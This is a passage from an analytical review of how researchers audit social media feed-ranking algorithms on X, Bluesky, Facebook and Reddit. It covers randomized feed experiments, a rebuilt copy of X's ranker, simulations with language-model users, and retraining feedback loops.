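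Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same Twitter data to study which accounts the ranking favoured. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or retweeted it. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of 376 matched participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

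This suggests the ranking could favour one side without detecting anyone's politics. An objective that rewards agitation would be enough if one side posted more of it. But the analysis is correlational, and attention from Musk could be a proxy for ordinary popularity or for special treatment in the code.

### Do replies explain the mismatch on X?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect such a mismatch to a particular scoring weight. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users of X. The participants also completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance. The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed, and estimated which values made a post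 from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

They compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The values in posts from followed accounts matched people's own fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302. For the values that X amplified, the correlation was −0.150. X was therefore somewhat more likely to promote posts at odds with users' stated values.

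The researchers then examined what people did with posts:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the For You feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table supports this only for replies by Democrats, not for likes or reposts.

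Epstein and colleagues suggest that X learns from these arguments. Someone replies to an infuriating post, the model predicts more replies to similar posts, and the heavy weight on replies moves those posts up the feed, where they provoke more replies. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but in the 2023 code a predicted reply counted for 27 times as much as a predicted like. If those weights were applied to the recorded actions, replies would supply 66% of the weighted total if all the other actions were likes, and 50% if they were all reposts.

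The analysis of behaviour rests on only 961 labelled actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, divided between two parties. The weights were more than a year old when the researchers collected the feeds. In a replication, amplified values again correlated negatively with Democrats' own values (−0.199), but for Republicans the correlation was slightly positive (0.037). The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap between the parties than for a mismatch between amplified values and users' own values across both parties.

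The size of the effect is a further problem. Even the posts Democrats replied to were only slightly at odds with their values, at −0.070, so a feed that reproduced a mixture of their likes, reposts and replies would be unlikely to reach −0.229. The feedback loop might make up the difference, or X's model might rely on how everybody reacts to a post. If it does, part of the fault would lie in what the model learned, and reducing the reply weight would not remove it. Likes and reposts across the whole platform matched participants' values less well than their own did, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

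Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X could run one by lowering the reply weight for randomly chosen users and keeping everything else the same. Its 2025 code includes an option to vary weights by user and day, so X might already have suitable data.

X seems to have made a related change. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, calls the reply predictor "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait". According to Bier, X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts in July 2026, and ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) fell by an order of magnitude. Bier had access to the internal results, and his account supports the explanation based on replies, but he gave no figures or test design. The weights that X published in August raise the weight of a reply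 on friends' posts from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but is only a fourfold increase.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Paired feeds show what a ranking adds to a feed, but not whether it changes the people who use it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

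Of these, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching to the ranked feed separately from the effect of switching away from it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Seeing the criminal investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
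| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| Conservative views on all policy and news questions | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00* | 0.00* |

An asterisk marks an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Switching the ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. A small sample can't explain the missing effect, because three times as many people took part in the test of switching the ranking off.

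The researchers attribute the result to changes in which accounts people followed. People who were switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it introduced, and so keeps seeing their posts.

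A removal test can therefore understate a past effect. Suppose a teenager follows 50 accounts, two of them about dieting, and every account posts equally often. The chronological feed is then 4% diet posts. After a year of recommendations, the teenager follows 20 more diet accounts, which raises the chronological share to 31%, while the ranked feed contains 35%. An auditor who now switches the ranking off finds a drop of four points, although the recommender has raised the share of diet posts by 31 points since the start, from 4% to 35%.

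Paired feeds have the same weakness, because the Following feed already contains accounts that people found through the ranked one. An auditor can reduce the problem by including people who are new to the ranked feed and recording when and how they came to follow each account.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. For example, people who choose a chronological feed might want more control and react differently to the same posts. The researchers found that the results held after they adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but couldn't rule out an effect from traits they hadn't measured.

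The experiment does not establish why X's ranking favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33% and 32%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to engagement rather than ideological design. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a deliberate boost for certain accounts could also raise their likes.

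### Three rankings on Bluesky

Experiments on X compare a feed that outsiders can't inspect with one that they can. Bluesky, a smaller network with open code, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers there can know the rules of every feed they compare. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used Bluesky to test three rankings on 2,000 Americans over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranking maximised predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", promoted constructive political posts and penalised both toxic political posts and people who posted more than five times in a day.

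According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. People who saw the engagement ranking also came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party. The diversified ranking showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement ranking, and after the election, people who saw it enjoyed Bluesky more.

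The researchers wrote the ranking themselves and included no hidden boosts for favoured accounts, so this is good evidence that an engagement objective can amplify outrage without them. The growth after the election also shows how much the effect of one scoring rule can depend on what people are posting. But the ranking was a simple imitation of a commercial recommender, and the results don't show how much of the outrage on X or Facebook has the same cause.

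The comparison between the engagement and diversified rankings is the most useful for finding the cause, because both start from predicted engagement and the diversified version adds penalties and rewards to the score. The study's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), describes an even split between posts from followed accounts and posts from strangers, but only for the diversified feed. If the engagement feed had a different mix, some of the difference in toxicity could come from the mix rather than the scoring rule.

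The feeds had no significant effect on how often people posted, liked or shared. However, the researchers had told participants to log in twice a day and interact at least three times a week, which may have hidden some differences that would arise in ordinary use.

### Re-ranking a live feed

A browser extension allows a similar experiment on platforms that don't let outsiders build feeds. It intercepts the posts a platform sends, has a server score them, and displays them in a new order.

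Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 people in summer 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the following week, it moved flagged posts down for some people and inserted extra ones for others. The control groups' feeds kept X's order.

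People who saw 91% fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are uncertain (the first could be from 0.15 to 4.06). The much larger change in exposure did not produce a larger change in feeling, so an auditor shouldn't assume that halving the number of harmful posts would halve the harm. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

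The experiment shows that the order of posts affects people, but it does not show why X originally ranked them as it did. An exploratory analysis found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, while flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts. An engagement objective might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political. If so, penalising all political posts would reduce hostility but also demote reasonable discussion.

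#### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives:

| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
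| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of each party |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible sources across the political spectrum |

Taken together, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or political knowledge. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility slightly without losing much use, though users may not enjoy the change.

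The first two rankings are the most useful for finding the cause of harm because they only reorder posts that the platform had already chosen. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down significantly reduced polarisation on its own, whereas the one that only moved bridging posts up did not. The harm may therefore come from what the platforms promote rather than what they neglect, but finding a significant effect for only one ranking doesn't prove that the two differ. The other three rankings also changed which posts were available, so their effects can't be attributed to the order alone.

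After several months, the platform may also have adapted to what people click in the reordered feed and started sending the extension different posts. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured the effect after such adjustments had settled. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for all users, because creators would have a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but no experiment on a few thousand scattered users can test it.

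### Experiments run with the company

Companies can run larger and longer experiments than outsiders. Many use a holdback group, a random sample of users who don't receive a new feature, to measure the feature's long-term effects.

From 2016, Twitter kept 1% of users on a chronological feed as a long-running holdback group. Huszár and colleagues studied this group and found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though Efstratiou and colleagues note that the study found no evidence of amplification for extreme political groups. A long-running holdback group partly avoids the problem with removal tests, because its members have spent years without the ranked feed and have had less opportunity to follow accounts that it introduced. Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw, but didn't measure whether it changed their beliefs.

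Withholding a single change from some users is more useful for finding a cause than withholding the whole ranking. TikTok reportedly did this by keeping a control group without its measures against repetitive videos. This raises an ethical problem, because those users went without a protection the company thought might work.

#### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-known collaboration between a platform and outside researchers took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the outside researchers chose the questions and had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons.

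One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* says some people had proposed this to reduce polarisation. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but the researchers, led by Andrew Guess, detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes after up to three months. Experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

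The later dispute concerns the ranked feed, which the experiment's control group had and the chronological feed was compared with. University College Dublin reports that from about the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group. Guess and colleagues' paper had not taken this into account.

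Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy news normally makes up 6% of the ranked feed and 5% of the chronological one, and that emergency measures cut the ranked share to 3% but leave the chronological share unchanged. An experiment during the emergency would show that ranking reduces untrustworthy news by two percentage points, although it normally increases it by one.

The criticism is strongest against conclusions about misinformation. It does less damage to the finding on polarisation, because Meta's other experiments and the study of X by Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on polarisation from switching feeds. The persistence of follows may also help explain why Meta's test found no effect on political opinions, since the test only measured the effect of removing the ranking for people who had already used it.

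Meta changed the ranking during the experiment even though the academics were independent. An agreement with a platform should therefore also require a dated record of every ranking change during the test. If Meta had kept a random group of users on the normal ranking in November, comparing them with other users would also have shown what the emergency measures achieved.

### What replacing a whole feed leaves open

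A chronological feed has no engagement objective, but it also has no predictions for a model to get wrong and no logs for it to learn from. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore changes the objective, the model and the data at once. On X it also removes posts from strangers. Other comparisons change less, at least until the platform adapts to how people behave with the new feed:

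| Comparison | Scoring rule | Predictions | Available posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's ranked and chronological feeds | Replaced | Removed | No posts from strangers |
| Twitter's ranked feed and the stated-preference feed built by Milli and colleagues | Replaced | Replaced by people's answers | About 20 posts |
| Engagement and diversified rankings on Bluesky | Partly changed | Engagement predictions kept, others added | Possibly a different mix |
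| A platform's feed before and after an extension reorders it | Second rule added | Kept at first | Kept at first |
| Users with and without one new scoring weight | One weight changed | Kept at first | Kept at first |

A comparison of whole feeds can also miss effects that cancel out. X's ranking added posts from political activists, but it added even more entertainment. If the activists' posts increased dislike of the other party and the entertainment reduced it, switching the whole feed could leave average dislike unchanged. This might be one reason why moving one kind of post changed people's feelings in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, whereas switching X's entire ranking on or off did not.

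Even a large effect can have several explanations. Suppose an app randomly gives some teenagers a chronological feed, and stunt clips fall from 12% of what they see to 4%. The ranking contributed to the other teenagers' exposure, but the extra eight percentage points could come from a watch-time target, from a model that overestimates how long teenagers watch stunts, or from a shortlist full of strangers' videos. A regulator could use the result to justify making the chronological feed the default for teenagers, but not to determine whether removing watch time from the ranked feed would be enough.

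## Rebuilding the ranker to change one part at a time

Few platforms will let an outsider change one part of a live recommender, so an auditor can build a copy, change one part of it and compare the results. This method, counterfactual simulation, estimates what would have happened to the same posts under, say, a different scoring rule. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) connects the method to the DSA, because judging the risk from a ranking system requires evidence that a different system would have led to a better outcome.

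### From a copy to a comparison

1. Rebuild the ranker. The auditor programs the stages under study, from published code and weights where they exist, and trains a model to make the predictions that the scoring rule needs.
2. Calibrate the copy. The auditor adjusts the unknown numbers until the output matches observed data. For a video app, one such number might be how soon simulated teenagers stop scrolling.
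3. Validate it on other data. A copy tuned to match the length of real sessions will match it, so that agreement proves little. If the copy also reproduces the share of stunt clips in real feeds, that is evidence in its favour.
4. Change one part and keep everything else fixed, including the calibrated numbers. Calibrating again after the change could hide some of its effect.
5. Repeat the comparison under other assumptions, such as a different model design or different user behaviour.

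Even a well-validated copy can have the wrong mechanism. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that such simulations give sufficient explanations, not necessary ones, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A better test is therefore whether the copy predicts the result of a change the platform actually made. A copy of Facebook's ranker that predicted the fall in misinformation after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions would be more convincing than one that only reproduced earlier feeds.

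An auditor can also build several copies and see which fits best. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, trained models of user behaviour under different assumptions about a hidden recommender. The model with the correct assumption usually fitted best. But they tested this only on synthetic data derived from academic co-authorship networks, and the method can only choose among recommenders the auditor has thought of.

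### A copy of X's 2023 ranker

Li and Gao simulated X using 40.3 million posts about the US election from May to November 2024, when they believe X was still running the 2023 system. They labelled posts that linked to a website on either of two lists, one of low-credibility sites and one of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label.

Their copy has a neural network of the same design as X's, which predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes. It uses 18 inputs, whereas X's model used several thousand. The weights are X's published ones, except that Li and Gao had to choose a weight for quotes and set it at 2. A post's score then determines its exposure:

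exposure = 100.9 × (score of the post ÷ median score)

A post with twice the median score therefore gets about 202 views. The simulation leaves 78.4% of posts without any engagement. For the rest, it multiplies exposure by each predicted probability to get the expected number of likes, replies and so on, then adds random variation so that a few posts do far better than most.

Li and Gao calibrated three numbers to match the replies that real posts received: the 100.9, the share of posts with no engagement, and how unevenly engagement is spread. Their first three versions fitted poorly or unevenly, partly because a few very large reply counts distorted the estimates. In the fourth, they excluded the largest 5% of counts when estimating the spread.

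| Quantity | Observed | Simulated | Used in calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replies per post | 8.20 | 8.88 | Yes |
| Mean engagement per post | 17.89 | 15.98 | Only the replies |
| Hours until replies peak | 1.66 | 1.51 | No |
| Mean exposure of low-credibility posts, relative to high-credibility posts | 0.334 | 0.372 | No |
| Share of exposure going to the top 10% of posts | 98.1% | 82.5% | No |

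The last two rows are the most useful test because they compare the copy with X's own view counts, which weren't used in the calibration. The copy gets the ratio between the two kinds of source about right, but it spreads exposure too evenly. All five rows describe X under one scoring rule, so they don't test whether the copy responds to a new rule as X would.

### Five scoring rules

A weighted sum lets predicted likes replace predicted replies at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". They borrow psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. They classify likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful responses. In their view, the weighted sum favours low-credibility posts because quick reactions can make up for the thoughtful responses those posts lack.

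Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up a smaller share of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts (33.0%) than on high-credibility ones (46.4%).

Li and Gao compared the weighted sum with three rules that make quick reactions count for less when a post has few predicted replies and quotes. As a control, they kept the weighted sum but halved the weight on replies. In the table, T is the part of the score from replies and quotes, and Q is the part from likes and reposts. Posts A and B are invented, and neither gets any quotes. People like and repost post A but seldom reply to it (T = 0.54, Q = 1.05). Post B gets more replies (T = 1.35, Q = 0.24).

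| Rule | Formula | Score of A | Score of B | Change in exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | T + Q | 1.59 | 1.59 | |
| Multiplication | T × (1 + Q) | 1.11 | 1.67 | −16.1 |
| Ratio | (T + Q) ÷ (1 + Q/T) | 0.54 | 1.35 | −2.6 |
| Threshold | (T + Q) × g(T) | 0.45 | 1.06 | −37.8 |
| Halved reply weight | T/2 + Q | 1.32 | 0.92 | +1.5 |

The function g(T) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when T reaches the threshold, here 1. The last column comes from Li and Gao's simulation of 2,500 posts of each kind. The exposure gap is the mean exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts, so a negative change means low-credibility posts lose exposure relative to high-credibility ones. All four changes are statistically significant.

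Li and Gao then tried 2,083 other sets of weights. About three-quarters of them helped low-credibility posts, and only 1% had even half the threshold rule's effect. They also tested the weights that X published in August 2026, which changed the gap by +0.8 (standard error 0.71), so the effect could easily be zero. That test applied the new weights to four predictions from a copy of the old ranker, so it doesn't show how the weights affect X's current system.

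From all this, Li and Gao conclude that the cause is the form of the scoring rule, not its weights.

### How far the results support the argument

Li and Gao misleadingly say that the three alternative rules narrow the gap between low- and high-credibility sources. Low-credibility posts already got only about a third of the mean impressions of high-credibility posts, and the new rules widened the gap. The "advantage" of low-credibility posts is the difference between the exposure they get from a weighted sum and the exposure they would get from another rule. That comparison is legitimate, but it does not mean that X showed people more from unreliable sources than from reliable ones.

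The effect is also modest when total exposure stays the same. With the threshold at 1, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 5%. Li and Gao's figures imply a drop from about 44% to 42% in a sample where the two kinds of post were equally common.

#### Form or weights?

The ratio rule in the table is effectively a re-weighting. Its formula simplifies to T, which is why posts A and B score exactly 0.54 and 1.35. (Li and Gao add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes almost no difference.) A weighted sum that gives likes and reposts a weight of zero produces the same scores. Li and Gao tested that weighted sum separately and cite its result, 6.9% of the threshold rule's effect, as evidence that re-weighting fails. Yet they count the ratio rule as evidence that changing the form succeeds, even though its effect of −2.6 is also about 7% of the threshold rule's −37.8.

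Some other re-weightings did much better. One achieved 64% of the threshold rule's effect while keeping a correlation of at least 0.90 with the order under X's published weights. Li and Gao consider such changes too disruptive for a platform to adopt, but this commercial objection doesn't show that changing the weights can't reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts.

The 6.9% also counts against the proposed mechanism. If low-credibility posts gain mainly because likes and reposts stand in for replies, removing likes and reposts from the score should eliminate most of the gain, but in the simulation it removed very little.

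Much of the threshold rule's larger effect may come from how the copy turns scores into views. Exposure is proportional to score, so any rule that increases the ratio between scores will widen an existing difference in exposure. If two posts score 2 and 1, squaring the scores gives 4 and 1, which raises the first post's exposure from two to four times the second's without changing their order.

Li and Gao's own placebo test also supports this. They applied a similar threshold to likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. Its effect was 12.1 smaller than that of the original threshold, which implies a change of about −26. Rewarding quick reactions therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the effect that Li and Gao attribute to requiring thoughtful ones.

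The order of the posts is better evidence, because stretching the scores can't change it. The threshold rule moved 52.8% of low-credibility posts down the ranking, compared with 38.6% of high-credibility posts. The placebo tended to move high-credibility posts down instead. Requiring predicted replies therefore seems to work against low-credibility sources, but probably by much less than −37.8 suggests.

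#### What the copy leaves out

The public data don't record who saw what, so Li and Gao had to train their copy of the ranker on each post's total counts, not on individual viewers' reactions. For the posts they matched on engagement, it predicts, on average, a nearly 50% chance of a like, whereas posts in the full dataset received about 19 likes per 1,000 views. The copy seems to predict whether anyone will like a post.

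This could make the copy give quick reactions less influence than X's real scoring rule does. Likes and reposts supply about 14% of a typical low-credibility post's score in the copy, but they would supply about 35% if the score used the average numbers of likes, reposts, replies and quotes in the full dataset.

None of the 18 inputs describes the viewer, so the copy can't personalise a feed. It can estimate how a scoring rule affects a post's average exposure, but not whether the rule draws a particular teenager into a run of diet videos.

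The simulation also stops after one step. Users never change their habits, authors never change what they post, and nobody retrains the model on the new engagement. This isolates the immediate effect of the objective, which helps with attribution, but it can't detect a feedback loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) do retrain their recommenders in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, though in a simulated online shop.

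Li and Gao report that their finding held in 46 robustness checks. Several are informative, including retraining the model with different random starting values and replacing it with another design. But three of the checks changed the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 50,000 and 100,000. The number of users doesn't enter the calculation, so these checks had to give identical results and add no support for the finding.

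#### Is a reply a sign of thought?

The threshold rule assumes that a reply reflects more thought than a like. Replying takes more effort, but the evidence from X on disagreement and ragebait suggests that people often reply in anger. A rule that requires predicted replies could therefore promote provocative posts.

Li and Gao's data give the assumption some support. Longer posts drew relatively more replies, while posts with angry or disgusted language drew slightly more reposts. However, posts by prominent authors drew relatively the most replies, which may reflect fame more than thought.

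Their tests of individual claims are less favourable. They had a language model rate 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, and the threshold rule moved the posts rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They repeated the test with 851 posts that had Community Notes, which are corrections or context written by X's users. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the rule would again demote them slightly less. One likely reason is that false claims attract people who want to correct them.

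Li and Gao therefore do not present the rule as a detector of misinformation. The rule looks helpful if an auditor measures exposure to unreliable websites, but slightly counterproductive if the auditor measures exposure to misleading claims. The study is a good reason to ask X for a live test of a threshold on replies, with abuse and ragebait among the outcomes, but it isn't strong enough to justify ordering X to adopt one.

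### Simulated users built on language models

Li and Gao's simulated users can't read posts, but other researchers simulate users with language-model personas like the ones Morosini and colleagues used on X. These personas can respond to a post's wording, follow new accounts and write their own posts, so a simulation can include changes in the network and in the supply of content.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 such users, whose personas came from an American election survey. Each feed showed five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers, favoring strangers' posts that many users had reposted. The users sorted themselves into political groups, and the researchers' figures imply that about 92% of follows were between users in the same group. When the researchers instead showed strangers' posts chronologically, followers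 became much less concentrated on a few accounts, but the political sorting remained.

They suggest that the sorting comes from how people repost and follow, not from the ranking. They also write that the sorting arose without recommendation algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that chose half its posts by popularity. The chronological version is better evidence. It shows that reposting and following are enough to create echo chambers among simulated users, but not that they cause the echo chambers on X.

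#### Validating simulated users

A plausible conversation is poor evidence that a simulation works. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the simulated users' behaviour seemed believable. They recommend checking the behaviour that the simulation is meant to explain. In a study of ranking, that behaviour is how people share posts and respond to what they see.

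Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked their simulation against a YouTube experiment with real people. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 posts and added news to some of them. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, news's share of the users' engagement rose by 1.33 points when the researchers inserted two posts and by 1.11 points when they inserted four. The equivalent figure in the YouTube experiment was 1.36, although that study measured viewing.

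This agreement supports the results for adding news, but the researchers had no comparable human experiment for their most striking result, which was about position. Simulated users engaged with news about seven times as often when the two added posts were near the top of the feed as when they were in random places. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning. The researchers warn that this could explain part of the effect. Position is what matters most in an audit of ranking, so an auditor needs to validate the response to position as well as the response to extra news.

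Small design choices can also change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game where players cooperate or defect. Rewriting the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their simulated social network, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten slightly strengthened the echo chambers. They argue that claims about policy need the most demanding checks, across several language models and several designs.

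Simulated users have two further weaknesses that matter for audits of harm. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites evidence that they struggle to reproduce toxic behaviour, so a simulation may underestimate how much abuse a ranking provokes. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affects what the user likes. An auditor comparing a watch-time objective with a satisfaction objective could mistake this error for a difference between the objectives.

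Records of real behaviour allow stronger checks. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated comments with what the same users wrote. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated reactions with the results of real A/B tests of food recommendations. The second comparison is closer to what an auditor needs because it tests the simulated response to a change.

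If simulated users pass such checks, an auditor can combine them with a replaceable ranker. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated video app with separate modules for users, videos and platform policies, so an auditor could replace its recommendation policy without changing the other modules. To draw conclusions about TikTok, the auditor would still have to calibrate each module to TikTok's data.

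### The access a rebuild needs

| What the auditor needs | For a rough copy | For a faithful simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Published code and weights | The rule and weights in force on each date |
| Predictions | A new model trained on public counts | The platform's trained model or its stored predictions |
| Competing posts | A sample of public posts | The shortlist for each request |
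| Users' behaviour | Averages or simulated users | Records of what people saw and did |
| What the result can show | The likely direction of an average effect | The immediate effect on a particular group's feeds |

Researchers can attempt a rough copy with public data, but published code is of limited help. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) reports that X left out the top-level files needed to assemble its released code into a working system. The paper ranks posts by their number of likes instead. Li and Gao built a much closer copy of X's ranker, but they lacked the individual users' engagement histories that X's current model takes as input.

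An auditor can sometimes run a faithful simulation without rebuilding anything. If the platform has stored the shortlist and predictions for past requests, the auditor can recalculate every score with a different weight. Suppose a regulator replays 100,000 requests from 13- to 15-year-olds on the imaginary video app with the weight on watch time set to zero. If stunt clips fall from 12% to 7% of the first 30 videos, that weight was contributing to the exposure. If they stay near 12%, the shortlist may contain little else, or the other predictions may favour the same clips.

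Such a replay needs no new training and changes nothing for users, so it may fall within the Commission's power to order access to databases and algorithms. Vetted researchers could request the stored predictions. Testing a new prediction target would also require the platform's logs, training code and computers.

The regulator should first replay an old A/B test in which the platform changed one weight, and compare the predicted feeds with the feeds users in the test received. Even an accurate replay can't show how teenagers would have reacted to the videos that replaced the stunt clips, because they never saw those videos.

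## Testing for feedback loops, biased logs and chance in training

Replaying stored predictions can't show whether they are wrong. If a model overestimates how much children want stunt clips, the error could come from training on its own earlier recommendations, from logs biased in some other way, or from chance in a single training run.

An auditor with enough access to a platform's models and logs could test for feedback loops, biased logs and chance in training, but no published audit of a deployed platform appears to have tested for all three. The existing evidence comes from simulations, small public datasets and one experiment on a live video app.

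### Feedback loops

A recommender influences the data it will later learn from. One round of this loop has four steps:

Fₜ = rank(Mₜ, O)

Dₜ = react(Uₜ, Fₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = train(D₁, …, Dₜ, O)

Uₜ₊₁ = adapt(Uₜ, Fₜ)

In round t, the model Mₜ and the objective O produce the feed Fₜ. Users with preferences Uₜ react to it, and the platform logs their reactions as Dₜ. It then trains the next model, Mₜ₊₁, on the logs so far. The feed may also change what people like. Stoecker and colleagues distinguish the loop through the model from the loop through people's preferences, and stopping the first doesn't stop the second.

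A small imbalance can grow quickly. Suppose an app has only stunt clips and cooking videos, and viewers like 30% of the videos they see of each type. By chance, stunt clips start with 55% of the feed, so they collect 55% of the likes. The app retrains its model only on the latest like counts and gives each type a share of the feed proportional to the square of its likes. Stunt clips have 60% of the feed after the first retraining, and the next three raise their share to 69%, 83% and 96%, although viewers never preferred them.

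#### Simulations of repeated retraining

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares recommenders that learned once with recommenders that retrained in every round, using 100 simulated users with fixed preferences. It measures how many items similar users had in common, relative to an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

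When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it kept rising, except under a recommender that chose at random. Users gained nothing from the extra similarity. In general, those whose behaviour converged the most got the least value from what they consumed.

The recommenders in this comparison differed in more than retraining. Each could suggest only items that existed when it was last trained, so those trained once missed the ten new items that arrived in each later round. They also started with 50 rounds of data from before any recommendations, whereas the retrained ones started with ten. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from stale suggestions.

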